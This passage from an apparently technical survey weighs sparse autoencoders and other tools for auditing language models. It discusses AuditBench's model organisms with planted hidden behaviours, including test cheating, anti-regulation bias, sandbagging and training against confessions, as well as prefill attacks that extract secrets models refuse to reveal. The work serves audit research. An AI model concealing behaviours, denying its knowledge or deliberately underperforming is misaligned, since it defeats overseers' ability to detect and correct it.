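| Scaffolded text completion | The target continues up to 100 varied openings of documents | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | The target writes the user's next message in up to 100 conversations | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The target continues up to 100 answers whose first words are already written | 51.6% |
| None | Chat only | 35.5% |
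| The same three, unscaffolded | The investigator writes each input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Supplies summaries of 50 automated conversations that looked concerning or bizarre | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a direction for honest answers to the target's activations | 22.3% |

"Scaffolded" means that a second language model writes a batch of inputs and returns all the results at once. SAEs gave little benefit in any of the four groups of models. The logit lens, which the researchers applied here to the target's activations, also gave little benefit in any group.

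The best tool, scaffolded text completion, worked much better when the researchers had planted the behaviour by training on documents rather than conversations. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. The four groups are the same size, so its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the two trained on conversations. A model that has learned a behaviour from documents may simply write similar documents when given a blank page, and an auditor can't count on that in a model trained in a more ordinary way.

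The five tools that read or change activations had a similar problem. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with weaker training against confessions, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training. In the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, the largest improvement over plain chat from any kind of tool was 2.1 points.

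### The model that disliked AI regulation

In one case, SAEs made a clear difference. The planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which the model expressed only when discussing specific legislation. An investigator who never mentions a law is unlikely to notice it. These are the results for the document-trained version with weaker training against confessions:

| Extra tool | Successful runs (of 16) |
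|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 15 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 15 |

The SAE tool listed latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The investigator then asked the model about AI policy and found that it opposed regulation of AI in particular. This matches the position paper's account of discovery, because the latents supplied a topic that nobody had named and the investigator confirmed the behaviour with ordinary questions.

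However, this is a favourable example, which Sheshadri and colleagues picked to illustrate a tool that helped. If the SAE had no effect, a gap as large as 1 against 8 would arise about 1.5% of the time, so one such gap could easily occur by chance among 56 models. The investigator's route from the latents to the answer makes chance a less likely explanation. But this model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used while developing their tools, including the filter that decides which latents the investigator gets. Three other tools, two of which need no access to activations, did much better than the SAE on the same model.

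### Why a good clue may not produce an answer

Some tools that provided useful evidence did not help the investigator, a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". For the model that cheats on programming tests, for example, the SAE tool listed a latent labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is closely related to the planted behaviour. The investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding, and never tested the model on an impossible problem.

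The label is an obvious clue to someone who already knows the answer, but to anyone else it fits many possibilities, including that the model is good at programming. The investigator has to imagine a specific behaviour and then a situation that would reveal it. OpenAI's researchers avoided this difficulty with the toxic persona latent because they already had a misbehaviour to measure.

The same difficulty affects evidence from ordinary text. One model becomes drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this escalating enthusiasm directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy and missed the behaviour.

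Evidence can also distract investigators. Those that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that investigators with chat alone rarely raised. Honesty steering made models claim faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never called the tool. With prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the target would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding removes both problems by generating varied inputs automatically, which is why the same techniques went from useless to best in the benchmark. The comparison between SAEs and the top three tools therefore partly reflects how much help the investigator had in using them.

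The gap complicates any test of discovery. Because full runs are expensive, Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools with a cheaper test, in which a language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether each output would help an auditor find it. This test measures whether the output contains a clue, but not whether an auditor would recognise it. A more capable investigator than Haiku might recognise more of the clues.

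### What the SAE tool left out

The SAE tool in AuditBench had no settings. It always returned latents from the same 50 questions, such as "What are you not allowed to say?", and the investigator couldn't run the SAE on a question of its own. After learning about the regulation latents, for example, the investigator couldn't check which latents activated when the model discussed a particular law. With the scaffolded tools, it could supply a hint and get a new batch of results on the topic it suspected.

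None of the 50 prompts involves writing code, recommending a policy or citing a source. If a behaviour appears only in such situations, the relevant latents may not activate. The models trained on documents could be an exception, since questions about hidden goals might lead them to recall what the documents said about PRISM-4.

The tool also ranked latents by how strongly they activated, whereas Wang and colleagues had ranked them by how much fine-tuning had changed them. The tool kept the 50 strongest latents at each token, so 50 prompts of 30 tokens each would give 75,000 entries. Most of these would have appeared in the unmodified Llama too.

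Haiku then filtered the list twice, first dropping latents that seemed grammatical or generic, then dropping whole token positions whose latents had no common theme. For the second filter, Haiku was instructed to reject latents about the assistant's communication style. Several of the planted behaviours are stylistic, such as flattery and growing peppiness, so this filter may have removed the most relevant latents. Any such loss probably did little harm for flattery, because the investigator could reliably detect it by chatting with the model.

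Goodfire had trained the dictionary on the ordinary Llama model, so if fine-tuning created a new direction for the planted behaviour, no latent would match it. The first filter also discarded any latent without a meaningful description, so the investigator never saw the unlabelled latents that Jiang and colleagues suspected were related to harmful content. The effect of this filtering on the scores is unknown but was probably small, since the planted behaviours include flattery, political bias and invented citations but nothing like violence or weapons. The filtering would matter more to someone auditing a model for dangerous behaviour.

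These limits mean that AuditBench tested one way of giving an SAE to an investigator. They don't fully explain why the SAE did worse than activation oracles in the regulation case, because the oracle tool used the same 50 prompts and also had no settings.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in plain English about a model's activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes it as a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned to accept an activation along with a question. The researcher takes an activation from some layer of the original model, inserts it into the first layer of the copy and asks, for example, what it represents.

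*Activation Oracles* (2025), co-written by Kantamneni of the 113-dataset study, trained such models to work out a system prompt from activations, classify texts, and predict the text around an activation. More training data and more varied tasks both helped the oracles generalise. They were never trained on activations from fine-tuned models, which put them at the same disadvantage as Goodfire's dictionary.

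Like an SAE, an oracle can help with a target that nobody has named, since the question can be as open as "what is this about?" Its output is a sentence instead of a list of latents, so the investigator has less to sort through. AuditBench asked the same question five times at each token to get varied descriptions. Oracles and a form of steering derived from prefilling were the best activation-based tools, and each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

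However, an oracle's answer may be wrong and is hard to check. A latent comes with texts that activate it, which anyone can read to judge whether its label is right, whereas an oracle gives only a claim. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports that researchers see the lack of calibration training, which would teach an oracle how confident to be, as one reason current oracles are hard to use for safety. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. In the study of evaluation awareness, researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then also asked with the two options swapped to correct for any preference for the last one.

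Training an oracle for a particular job can also backfire. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that oracles trained on activations from models with a secret word could develop blind spots for specific concepts instead of getting better at reading them. An auditor relying on such an oracle might miss the information it was supposed to reveal.

### Secrets that a model refuses to tell

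Hidden knowledge is a simpler target than hidden behaviour. In an early example, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) studied a model trained to give hints about the word "smile" without using it. An SAE latent for that word activated strongly on many tokens of the hints.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on three kinds of secret. The first was again a hidden word. The second was an instruction in Base64 (a standard text encoding) that the model followed but would not reveal. The third was the user's gender, which the model used in its advice but denied knowing. Marks, Nanda and Conmy, who had all taken part in the debate over the harmful-intent experiment, were co-authors.

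A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It read one exchange with the target, along with the output of one tool, and guessed the secret. For the SAE tool, the researchers ranked each latent $f$ by

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \,\ln\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is its average strength on the chosen tokens and $d_f$ is how often it activates on text in general. Suppose one latent has a strength of 2 and activates on 10% of tokens, while another has a strength of 1.5 and activates on 0.1%. They score 4.6 and 10.4, so the weaker but rarer latent ranks higher. This pushes down latents that are strong on almost any text, which AuditBench's ranking by strength alone did not do.

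On ordinary requests, both SAEs and the logit lens improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. They gave little or no help when the researchers applied them to the original model, which didn't have the secret, so the improvement came from what the target had learned. Lists of tokens worked better than SAE labels, partly because a single word or a gender is easy to express as a token. The result also fits the many earlier cases in which a latent's label was vaguer than the latent.

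When the researchers asked the target directly for its secret, the best attacks needed no access to activations. One was to write the first words of the target's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue, and another was to have it write the user's next message. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. SAEs also helped in those two settings, but less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case the activations may contain no trace of it. Almost nothing worked on the hidden word, although combining the attacks with a request for the word in another language helped.

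The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, and for gender there were only two options. A researcher with that much information could have trained a probe. These experiments therefore test how well a known type of fact can be extracted, which is easier than noticing an unexpected behaviour. Cywiński and colleagues also acknowledge that a longer conversation might reveal the same secrets without special tools.

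### How the planting affects the result

In an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues reported better results for tools that use activations. They trained the hidden-word and gender models on little besides the secret, which biased the activations towards it whatever the model was writing and made the secret word unrealistically easy to find. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated chat data.

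Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in small models: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that, with few exceptions, every version showed the quirk about equally often. Any difference between versions in how easily a tool could find the quirk would then come mostly from the training method.

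Success depended heavily on how the quirk was planted, so results on one kind of planted behaviour are a poor guide to results on another. One training method mixed the quirk into less than 2.5% of the data from a model's original preference training, which is closer to how an accidental quirk might arise. Activation oracles identified the quirk 10.8% of the time on average in these models, compared with 41.1% across all the directly trained models. The researchers also trained fresh models on the answers of models that had a quirk. This cut the oracles' success to 16.3%, even though the new models showed the quirk about as often as the original models.

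They also tried SAEs from Gemma Scope 2 on 12 of the models. For each model, they ran 50 prompts unrelated to its quirk, selected up to 150 latents that had risen most compared with the original model, and had a language model judge which of the latents' labels were relevant to the quirk. To estimate how many labels would look relevant by chance, they also scored each model for a quirk it didn't have and set a threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores.

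Only one of the 12 models passed the threshold, with 6.2% of its latents relevant against the required 5.7%. Each model had a 5% chance of passing by accident, so about one pass would be expected even if the SAEs had found nothing. The judge also knew the quirk, and an auditor who had to guess it would have found the task harder.

When the prompts were about military subjects, all five models with the submarine quirk passed. An auditor would need to suspect the military topic already to benefit from this, and without such a hint the SAE gave no usable lead. However, the test used models of only a billion parameters and one dictionary of about 16,000 latents. The thresholds were also imprecise, because each was based on only seven scores.

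Szablewski and colleagues found that tools generally did better when they could compare a model with the version from before the quirk was planted. Many leading models have no natural earlier version to compare against, because their behaviour develops over many training stages. An SAE method that depends on this comparison would be harder to use on them.

### Faults that nobody planted

Cywiński and colleagues noted in 2025 that outside auditors can usually only send inputs to an unreleased model and read its outputs, so they cannot use SAEs. Developers do have access to activations. In Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, SAEs did not beat a simpler method, but the team already knew what to look for.

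Sheshadri and colleagues came across a real unknown, a behaviour they had not meant to plant. After running the first version of AuditBench, they had a language model read 11,060 transcripts of investigations and look for odd behaviour other than the planted kind. The only oddity they could reproduce was that some models, after answering, went on to write the user's reply. It appeared in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost all from models with the stronger training against confessions. They traced it to a bug that had replaced the assistant's answer with a user's message in about 11% of the training pairs for those models. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment, so the published success rates come from the corrected models.

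Nobody had specified this fault beforehand, and a language model found it by reading ordinary text, where it was plainly visible. Tools that read activations should have a better chance with behaviour that leaves few signs in the output, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. In a 2025 auditing game run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could use only inputs and outputs failed to identify the sandbagging models.

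## Recovering variables known to be present

A model that plays a board game gives researchers hundreds of right answers to look for, rather than the one they get from planting a behaviour, because the moves so far determine what is on every square. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, OthelloGPT, on lists of moves from Othello, without ever showing it a board. Players take turns placing discs, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it traps in a line, so a disc can change colour many times.

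### Black and white, or mine and yours

To test whether the model kept track of the Othello board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but small neural networks, one for each of the 64 squares according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), predicted the board accurately. This suggested that the model stored the board in a form that no linear probe could read.

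Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that linear probes can recover the board state from OthelloGPT when the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty". The model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports accuracies from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last. It also explains that these labels suit the model better than colours because a player looking for a legal move needs to know only which discs are their own and which are the opponent's.

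The first linear probes failed because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $c$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when $mc = 1$. If the activation holds $m$ and $c$ as two coordinates, the black discs are at (1,1) and (−1,−1), and the white ones are at (1,−1) and (−1,1). No straight line separates the two groups, but a small neural network can learn to separate them.

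A probe can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong target, even though the model represents a closely related one. This is a good argument for methods that don't need a target, but the researchers found the better target with more linear probes, without an SAE.

### Board squares in a dictionary

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAEs recover the board state without labels. They trained more than 500 SAEs on OthelloGPT and as many on a similar chess model. Many latents responded to surface properties such as particular tokens, but others detected a knight on f3, or a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. The interpretable latents usually described the game from the point of view of the player about to move, such as "my king is pinned". The first Othello probes had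 missed this description, but researchers already knew about it by the time the SAEs found it.

Karvonen and colleagues scored the dictionaries in two ways. Coverage takes each property $g$ in a list $G$, such as "there is a white knight on f3", and finds the latent that detects it best:

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_i F_1(i, g)$$

Here $F_1(i,g)$ is the F1 score of latent $i$ as a detector of $g$. Board reconstruction allows several latents per property. It uses 1,000 games to find every latent that detects a property with at least 95% precision, then predicts the property in new games whenever any of those latents is active. These are the best scores:

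| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SAE | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The SAEs captured most of the board, but usually not with one latent per square. Suppose a knight is on f3 in 100 positions, and four latents each activate on a different 25 of them and nowhere else. Each latent has perfect precision but only 25% recall, so its F1 score is 0.4. Together they identify all 100 positions, but someone reading them one at a time would still have to notice that all four indicate a knight on f3.

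The Othello coverage score is also less impressive than it looks, because a latent that is always active has an F1 score of 0.4 for any property that holds in a quarter of positions. A given chess piece is on a given square much less often, so the chess score of 0.48 is the better result.

Training used no labels, but both scores use labels to pick out the relevant latents from thousands. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the list of properties themselves and may have left out important ones. The scores therefore show that the dictionary contains latents that represent the board, but not that someone would have found them without already knowing about the board.

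Results also vary greatly between SAEs. Robert Huben and colleagues earlier reported that SAEs found only 9 of 180 board-state features in OthelloGPT. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) compared eight SAE designs with similar sparsity (L0) on the same model. The designs' reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, while a linear probe classified 99.4% of squares correctly.

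Cao and colleagues also looked for illegal moves without labels. They measured how far the activation moved between turns, compared with legal games, and flagged moves after which this distance became unusually short. This detected illegal moves with an AUROC of about 0.68 on raw activations and about 0.75 on the latents of the best SAE. An SAE helped when there were no labels, as expected from the discovery argument. But 0.75 is the best of eight results, and a linear probe trained on labelled illegal moves scored 0.94.

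### Synthetic data with a known dictionary

Synthetic data provides both the true variables and the directions that represent them, whereas board games provide only the variables. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data, and compared every true direction with the closest latent.

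When all the components were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. BatchTopK, one of the three, came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, the most common components were active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. This version produced the 7–9% recovery rate mentioned at the start. TopK again did best, at 43%, and all four explained about 71% of the variance.

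The SAEs recovered almost only the most common components. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of components account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data while ignoring nearly all the others. This is a serious problem for discovery because people are especially likely to have overlooked rare concepts.

The recovery rate depends heavily on how researchers build the data. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used 768 dimensions and about 60 active components. With 3,072 equally common components, the average cosine similarity between the true directions and TopK's matched latents was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. With 12,288 components, it fell to 0.18. The design that did best in the other study therefore failed badly with the larger number of components, even though all of them were equally common. Nobody knows which of these settings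 most resembles a real language model.

### Partly random dictionaries and untrained models

Real activations come with no list of true components, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary SAEs with versions that keep some weights at or near their random starting values. One version had a decoder with fixed random directions. Another had a fixed random encoder, so training could change only the thresholds and the decoder. In a third, the "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

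The partly random dictionaries came close to ordinary ones on automatic labelling (0.87 against 0.90), probing with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Causal editing means changing latents to alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving other facts alone. But the three versions did not do equally well:

| Dictionary | Variance explained (JumpReLU) | Causal editing (BatchTopK) |
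|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Random decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version is much less random than it sounds, because training can move a latent from its starting direction $r$ to $0.8r + 0.6u$, where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. Gemma-2-2B, the model in these tests, has 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given concept. After training, the similarity can rise to about 0.6. The version with a random decoder can also learn, because its encoder still determines when each latent activates.

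These comparisons show that a high score on the usual tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. In single-latent probing, for example, researchers use labels to choose the best of tens of thousands of latents, and some will match a concept by chance. The researchers who ran the comparisons describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs, and the findings don't show that ordinary latents are meaningless. They also don't undermine a hypothesis that has passed an independent test, such as the finding that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks, although a partly random dictionary might have suggested it too.

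In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs produced similarly interpretable latents for trained language models and for models with random weights. An untrained model still turns different words into different activations, so a latent can respond to one word or a group of words even though the model has learned nothing. A clear label therefore shows that a latent responds to something in the text, but not that the model has learned a concept.

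An untrained model does much worse when the target is something a model has to compute. Board reconstruction almost disappeared when Karvonen and colleagues tested an untrained model, and Simon and Zou saw a similar drop when they shuffled the weights of their protein model.

### Feature absorption

Even when a dictionary has a latent for a concept, the latent may fail to activate on some clear examples of it. One cause is feature absorption, which Smith and colleagues listed among the known defects of dictionaries. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give the example of a "math" latent that does not activate when a more specific "algebra" latent is active.

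Sparsity encourages this. Suppose "starts with s" has the direction (1,0), "starts with st" adds the direction (0,1), and the activation for "stone" is (1,1). A dictionary with these two directions needs two active latents, with strengths that add up to 2. If the second latent points along (1,1) instead, it can reconstruct "stone" by itself with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second uses fewer latents and has a lower L1 penalty. The "s" latent is then inactive on "stone", even though the word starts with s.

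*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured absorption of first letters in 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. A linear probe identified a word's first letter with 95.8% accuracy. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 40, absorption affected 22–32% of the words that the probe got right, compared with at most 2.4% in TopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 or more. In one small dictionary, the latent for "s" missed 682 words or word pieces that began with s. A latent for the fragment "st" picked up 306 of these, but it also responded to "estanding", which doesn't begin with s, so the two latents overlapped rather than one being nested within the other.

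The latents also rarely matched letters exactly. The "s" latent seemed to mean something like "s near the start". A description of the "b" latent scored 0.93 on a held-out sample, but only 0.55 as a detector of the letter across the whole vocabulary. A researcher relying on the first score would have missed the mismatch.

Absorption can mislead a search because the cases a latent misses aren't random. In the earlier example of chatbot complaints, the helpline latent's mistakes were unrelated to who complained. Suppose instead that all 60 complaints about helplines concern expensive phone numbers, and that a separate latent absorbs those 60 answers. The general helpline latent would be active only on the 40 answers that drew no complaints, so helplines would look harmless, but the latent for expensive numbers would top the list. The company would learn something narrower and possibly more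 useful, as long as it had not already discarded latents that looked too specific.

Tian and colleagues measured how often latents miss relevant text, whatever the cause. They showed a language model texts that activate a latent, had it write similar ones, and checked whether the latent activated on these too. Of 1,347 latents with excellent automatic-labelling scores, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations did not explain these failures, since people in a blind test rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for further real examples. Wider dictionaries had less reliable latents on average, so widening a dictionary to find more concepts may make its latents miss more relevant text.

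### When two training runs disagree

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn substantially different features when only their random starting values differ. A latent found in one SAE may therefore be missing from another.

The latents an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of BatchTopK latents had a close match in the 500-million-token SAE after training on 5 million tokens, rising to 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to its final quality at the smallest amount of data, so it was almost no indication that most of the latents would change with more training data.

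Disagreement between runs matters less if the latents that change carry little information. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and lie in small subspaces that recur between runs. For example, one run might learn the directions (1,0) and (0,1), and another the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. Both pairs span the same plane, so a linear probe could get the same information from either, but a person reading the latents might name them differently.

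Because SAE training is unstable, one dictionary contains only a sample of what training can discover. If a concept has a 30% chance of getting its own latent in each run, a single run will miss it 70% of the time, but five independent runs will all miss it only 17% of the time. Extra runs give the researcher more latents to read and more false leads to test, but can recover some of what a single run missed. They are less useful against absorption, because the training objective rewards absorption in every run.

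### A fish missing from the training data

A dictionary may also lack a concept because the SAE's training data had no examples of it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with photographs from ten classes, including the tench, a freshwater fish. They used an existing image model to turn the photographs into vectors, then trained SAEs with and without the tench vectors.

When training included tench, a single TopK latent detected them with an F1 score of 0.98, but without tench in training, the best combination of latents scored 0.80. For ReLU SAEs, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.74. The ReLU combination had 94% precision but found only 61% of the tench. Detection of the other nine classes barely changed.

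So a combination of latents learned from other things can represent much of a new concept. But Zhang and colleagues used tench labels to choose the combination, so they didn't discover the concept without labels. Someone reading the dictionary would find no tench latent and have no reason to try that combination. Tench was also the easiest of the ten classes to separate with a linear classifier, so results might be worse for a subtler concept.

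Zhang and colleagues suggest that an unusually low score for one concept could help reveal that it is new, but measuring that score also requires labels. Their work on Gemma-2-2B offers a way to search combinations of latents without choosing a target first. They took pairs of latents, collected the tokens that activate both, and asked a language model for a rule describing those tokens. It found a rule that fitted well for 31% of the pairs. For instance, a latent for forms of "add" and another for sorting verbs overlapped on words such as "add", "insert" and "delete". Other pairs were often active together but shared no clear meaning.

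### Replacing the encoder with sparse coding

Some of these failures may come from the way SAEs are built. An SAE's encoder calculates all the latent strengths in a single pass, and *Stop Probing, Start Coding* had already shown that a slower search can do better. Choi and colleagues use such a search throughout training, in a method called ConSDL. For each activation $x$, with the dictionary $W$ and offset $b$ held fixed, it finds the strengths

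$$a^* = \underset{a \ge 0}{\arg\min}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Wa - b\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$$

It then keeps the latents active in $a^*$ and recalculates their strengths without the L1 penalty, which avoids the shrinkage described at the start. It updates the dictionary and repeats the process. Another penalty discourages latents that are active together from pointing in nearly the same direction.

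ConSDL recovered the true components almost perfectly in all 16 of the study's synthetic settings, including those where TopK failed. A separate test showed that the search has to be part of training, because recalculating the strengths afterwards helps little if the dictionary is poor. For an ordinary ReLU SAE that had learned a good dictionary, recalculating the strengths raised their correlation with the true values from 0.83 to 0.98, but with a poor dictionary the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.17.

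On activations from two image models and two small language models, matched latents in the dictionaries from different ConSDL runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and their strengths had a correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six SAE designs, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best design on each measure.

On the synthetic data, agreement between dictionaries from different runs had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true ones. But agreement doesn't prove that a dictionary is correct, since a method that always returned the same arbitrary dictionary would have perfect agreement between runs. Duplicate latents can also inflate agreement. Without its penalty on similar directions, ConSDL had higher agreement between runs on one image model (0.85, against 0.78 with the penalty), but 5,564 of its 12,288 latents were duplicates.

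The more stable dictionaries also seemed to make finer distinctions. A ReLU SAE had one latent for beer bottles, while ConSDL had separate ones for features such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in a glass. But ConSDL was no better at detecting known concepts. On the 113 classification tasks from the Kantamneni study, it scored 0.78 using the five best latents on the language model Pythia-160M, slightly below the best SAE's 0.80.

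ConSDL takes more computation to train than an ordinary SAE, and Choi and colleagues have not tried it on models with billions of parameters. They also did not test whether ConSDL's finer latents help researchers find anything they would otherwise have missed.

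## How to test the discovery claim

Peng and colleagues call SAEs "powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts". It is hard to see what result would refute this, because the claim doesn't say what SAEs are supposed to beat. A version that could fail compares investigators who have an SAE with investigators who don't:

> Investigators who add an SAE to the best alternative tools will confirm more previously unspecified variables than investigators who use only those tools, given equal time, computing power and access to the model.

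A variable here is anything that changes what the model does, such as the topic of a request. Anything that investigators guessed in writing before they started doesn't count as unspecified. If $F_b(T)$ is the set of confirmed, unspecified variables that investigators find with tools $T$ and budget $b$, and $B$ is the set of alternative tools, the gain from the SAE is

$$\Delta_b = \mathbb{E}\,|F_b(B \cup \{\text{SAE}\})| - \mathbb{E}\,|F_b(B)|$$

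If the claim is true, $\Delta_b$ should be positive. It could be negative, because reading latents leaves less time for other tools. The quiver test for classifiers also measured what SAEs add to existing methods, but the researcher had to pick one classifier. Investigators can combine findings from every tool, so a tool that is worse on its own can still help.

### Hiding the answers

A third party should choose and plant the variables before anyone tunes the tools, and keep the list secret until the investigators have finished.

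*Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces OpenHypBench, a benchmark that works this way for tables of data. It doesn't involve SAEs, but much of its design would carry over. An automated system receives a table with 53 to 65 columns and at least a million rows, and has to work out what drives one outcome. One planted mechanism makes customers who last bought something more than 47 days ago six percentage points more likely to leave. The benchmark has 351 of these mechanisms across 15 tables, and the system isn't told how many to look for. The tables also contain decoys, which correlate with real causes but have no effect of their own.

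The evaluator keeps the program that generated the data. To check a proposed cause, it changes that variable in the program, generates 60,000 pairs of samples and measures how the outcome changes. A proposal that passes this check counts towards precision even if nobody planted it, while recall covers only the planted mechanisms. An SAE test needs the same rule because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, the ordinary model they started from had quirks of its own, so an investigator can report a real problem that nobody planted.

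OpenHypBench used Claude Opus 4.8 both to propose the mechanisms and to make the final decision on whether a system had recovered them. Copying this would be risky, because a baseline that relies on a language model might do well by guessing what another language model would plant. People should therefore write at least some of the targets.

### Baselines and random dictionaries

The alternatives should include the methods that have done best so far, such as scaffolded prompting, activation oracles and language models that compare large sets of answers. Each should get as much tuning as the SAE, on practice models that don't appear in the final test. It also makes sense to report the result both with and without dictionary training counted in the budget, because the developer of a new model has no existing dictionary to download.

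Another group of investigators should get a partly random dictionary with the same labelling and interface. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* showed that such dictionaries score almost as well as ordinary ones on the usual tests. If the partly random dictionary helps investigators as much as the ordinary one, the benefit may come from having a long list of topics to try rather than from anything the SAE learned about the model.

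The test also needs more than one dictionary. Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, studied a model that receives telescope images along with a map of where survey software detected objects. Moving the map by 25 pixels made the model underestimate a galaxy's brightness, with the image unchanged. Kendiukhov tried to repair the estimate by steering with directions from 15 SAEs. The share of the damage they repaired ranged from 26% to 75%, and changing only the random seed could move it by 18 percentage points. Thirteen of the 15 did worse than a difference of means, but a study that used only one of the other two would have reached the opposite conclusion.

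### Recovering, naming and using a variable

An SAE can fail at several points between the activations and the investigator's report, so the test should score them separately.

**Recovery** means that the dictionary has a latent for the variable. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defines this in two ways: the latent's direction is close enough to the true one, or the latent is active on the right inputs, as measured by F1. The second definition is more practical for planted behaviours, because the third party knows which inputs should trigger them but not which direction the model uses.

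**Naming** means the latent's label describes the variable. A judge who doesn't know which tool produced a label can compare it with the secret list.

**Use** means that an investigator reaches a specific claim that an experiment confirms. In most OpenHypBench failures, the system had come across a relevant variable but then got the form of the effect or its conditions wrong, for example by choosing the wrong cut-off. The best system had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.51.

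Suppose a dictionary has latents for 28 of 40 planted variables, 22 of those latents have accurate labels, and investigators confirm 18 of those. Better training might recover some of the 12 variables that have no latent, but the other ten losses call for better labels or better investigators. Readers who see only the final score of 18 can't tell how many variables were lost at each stage.

### An example with 40 variables

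Suppose those investigators followed up 200 leads from the SAE, and only their 18 variables turned out to be real. A second group followed up 100 leads from the best baseline, and only 20 turned out to be real variables. Both groups found 12 of the same variables.

| | Leads | Variables found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 20 | 20% | 50% |
| SAE | 200 | 18 | 9% | 45% |
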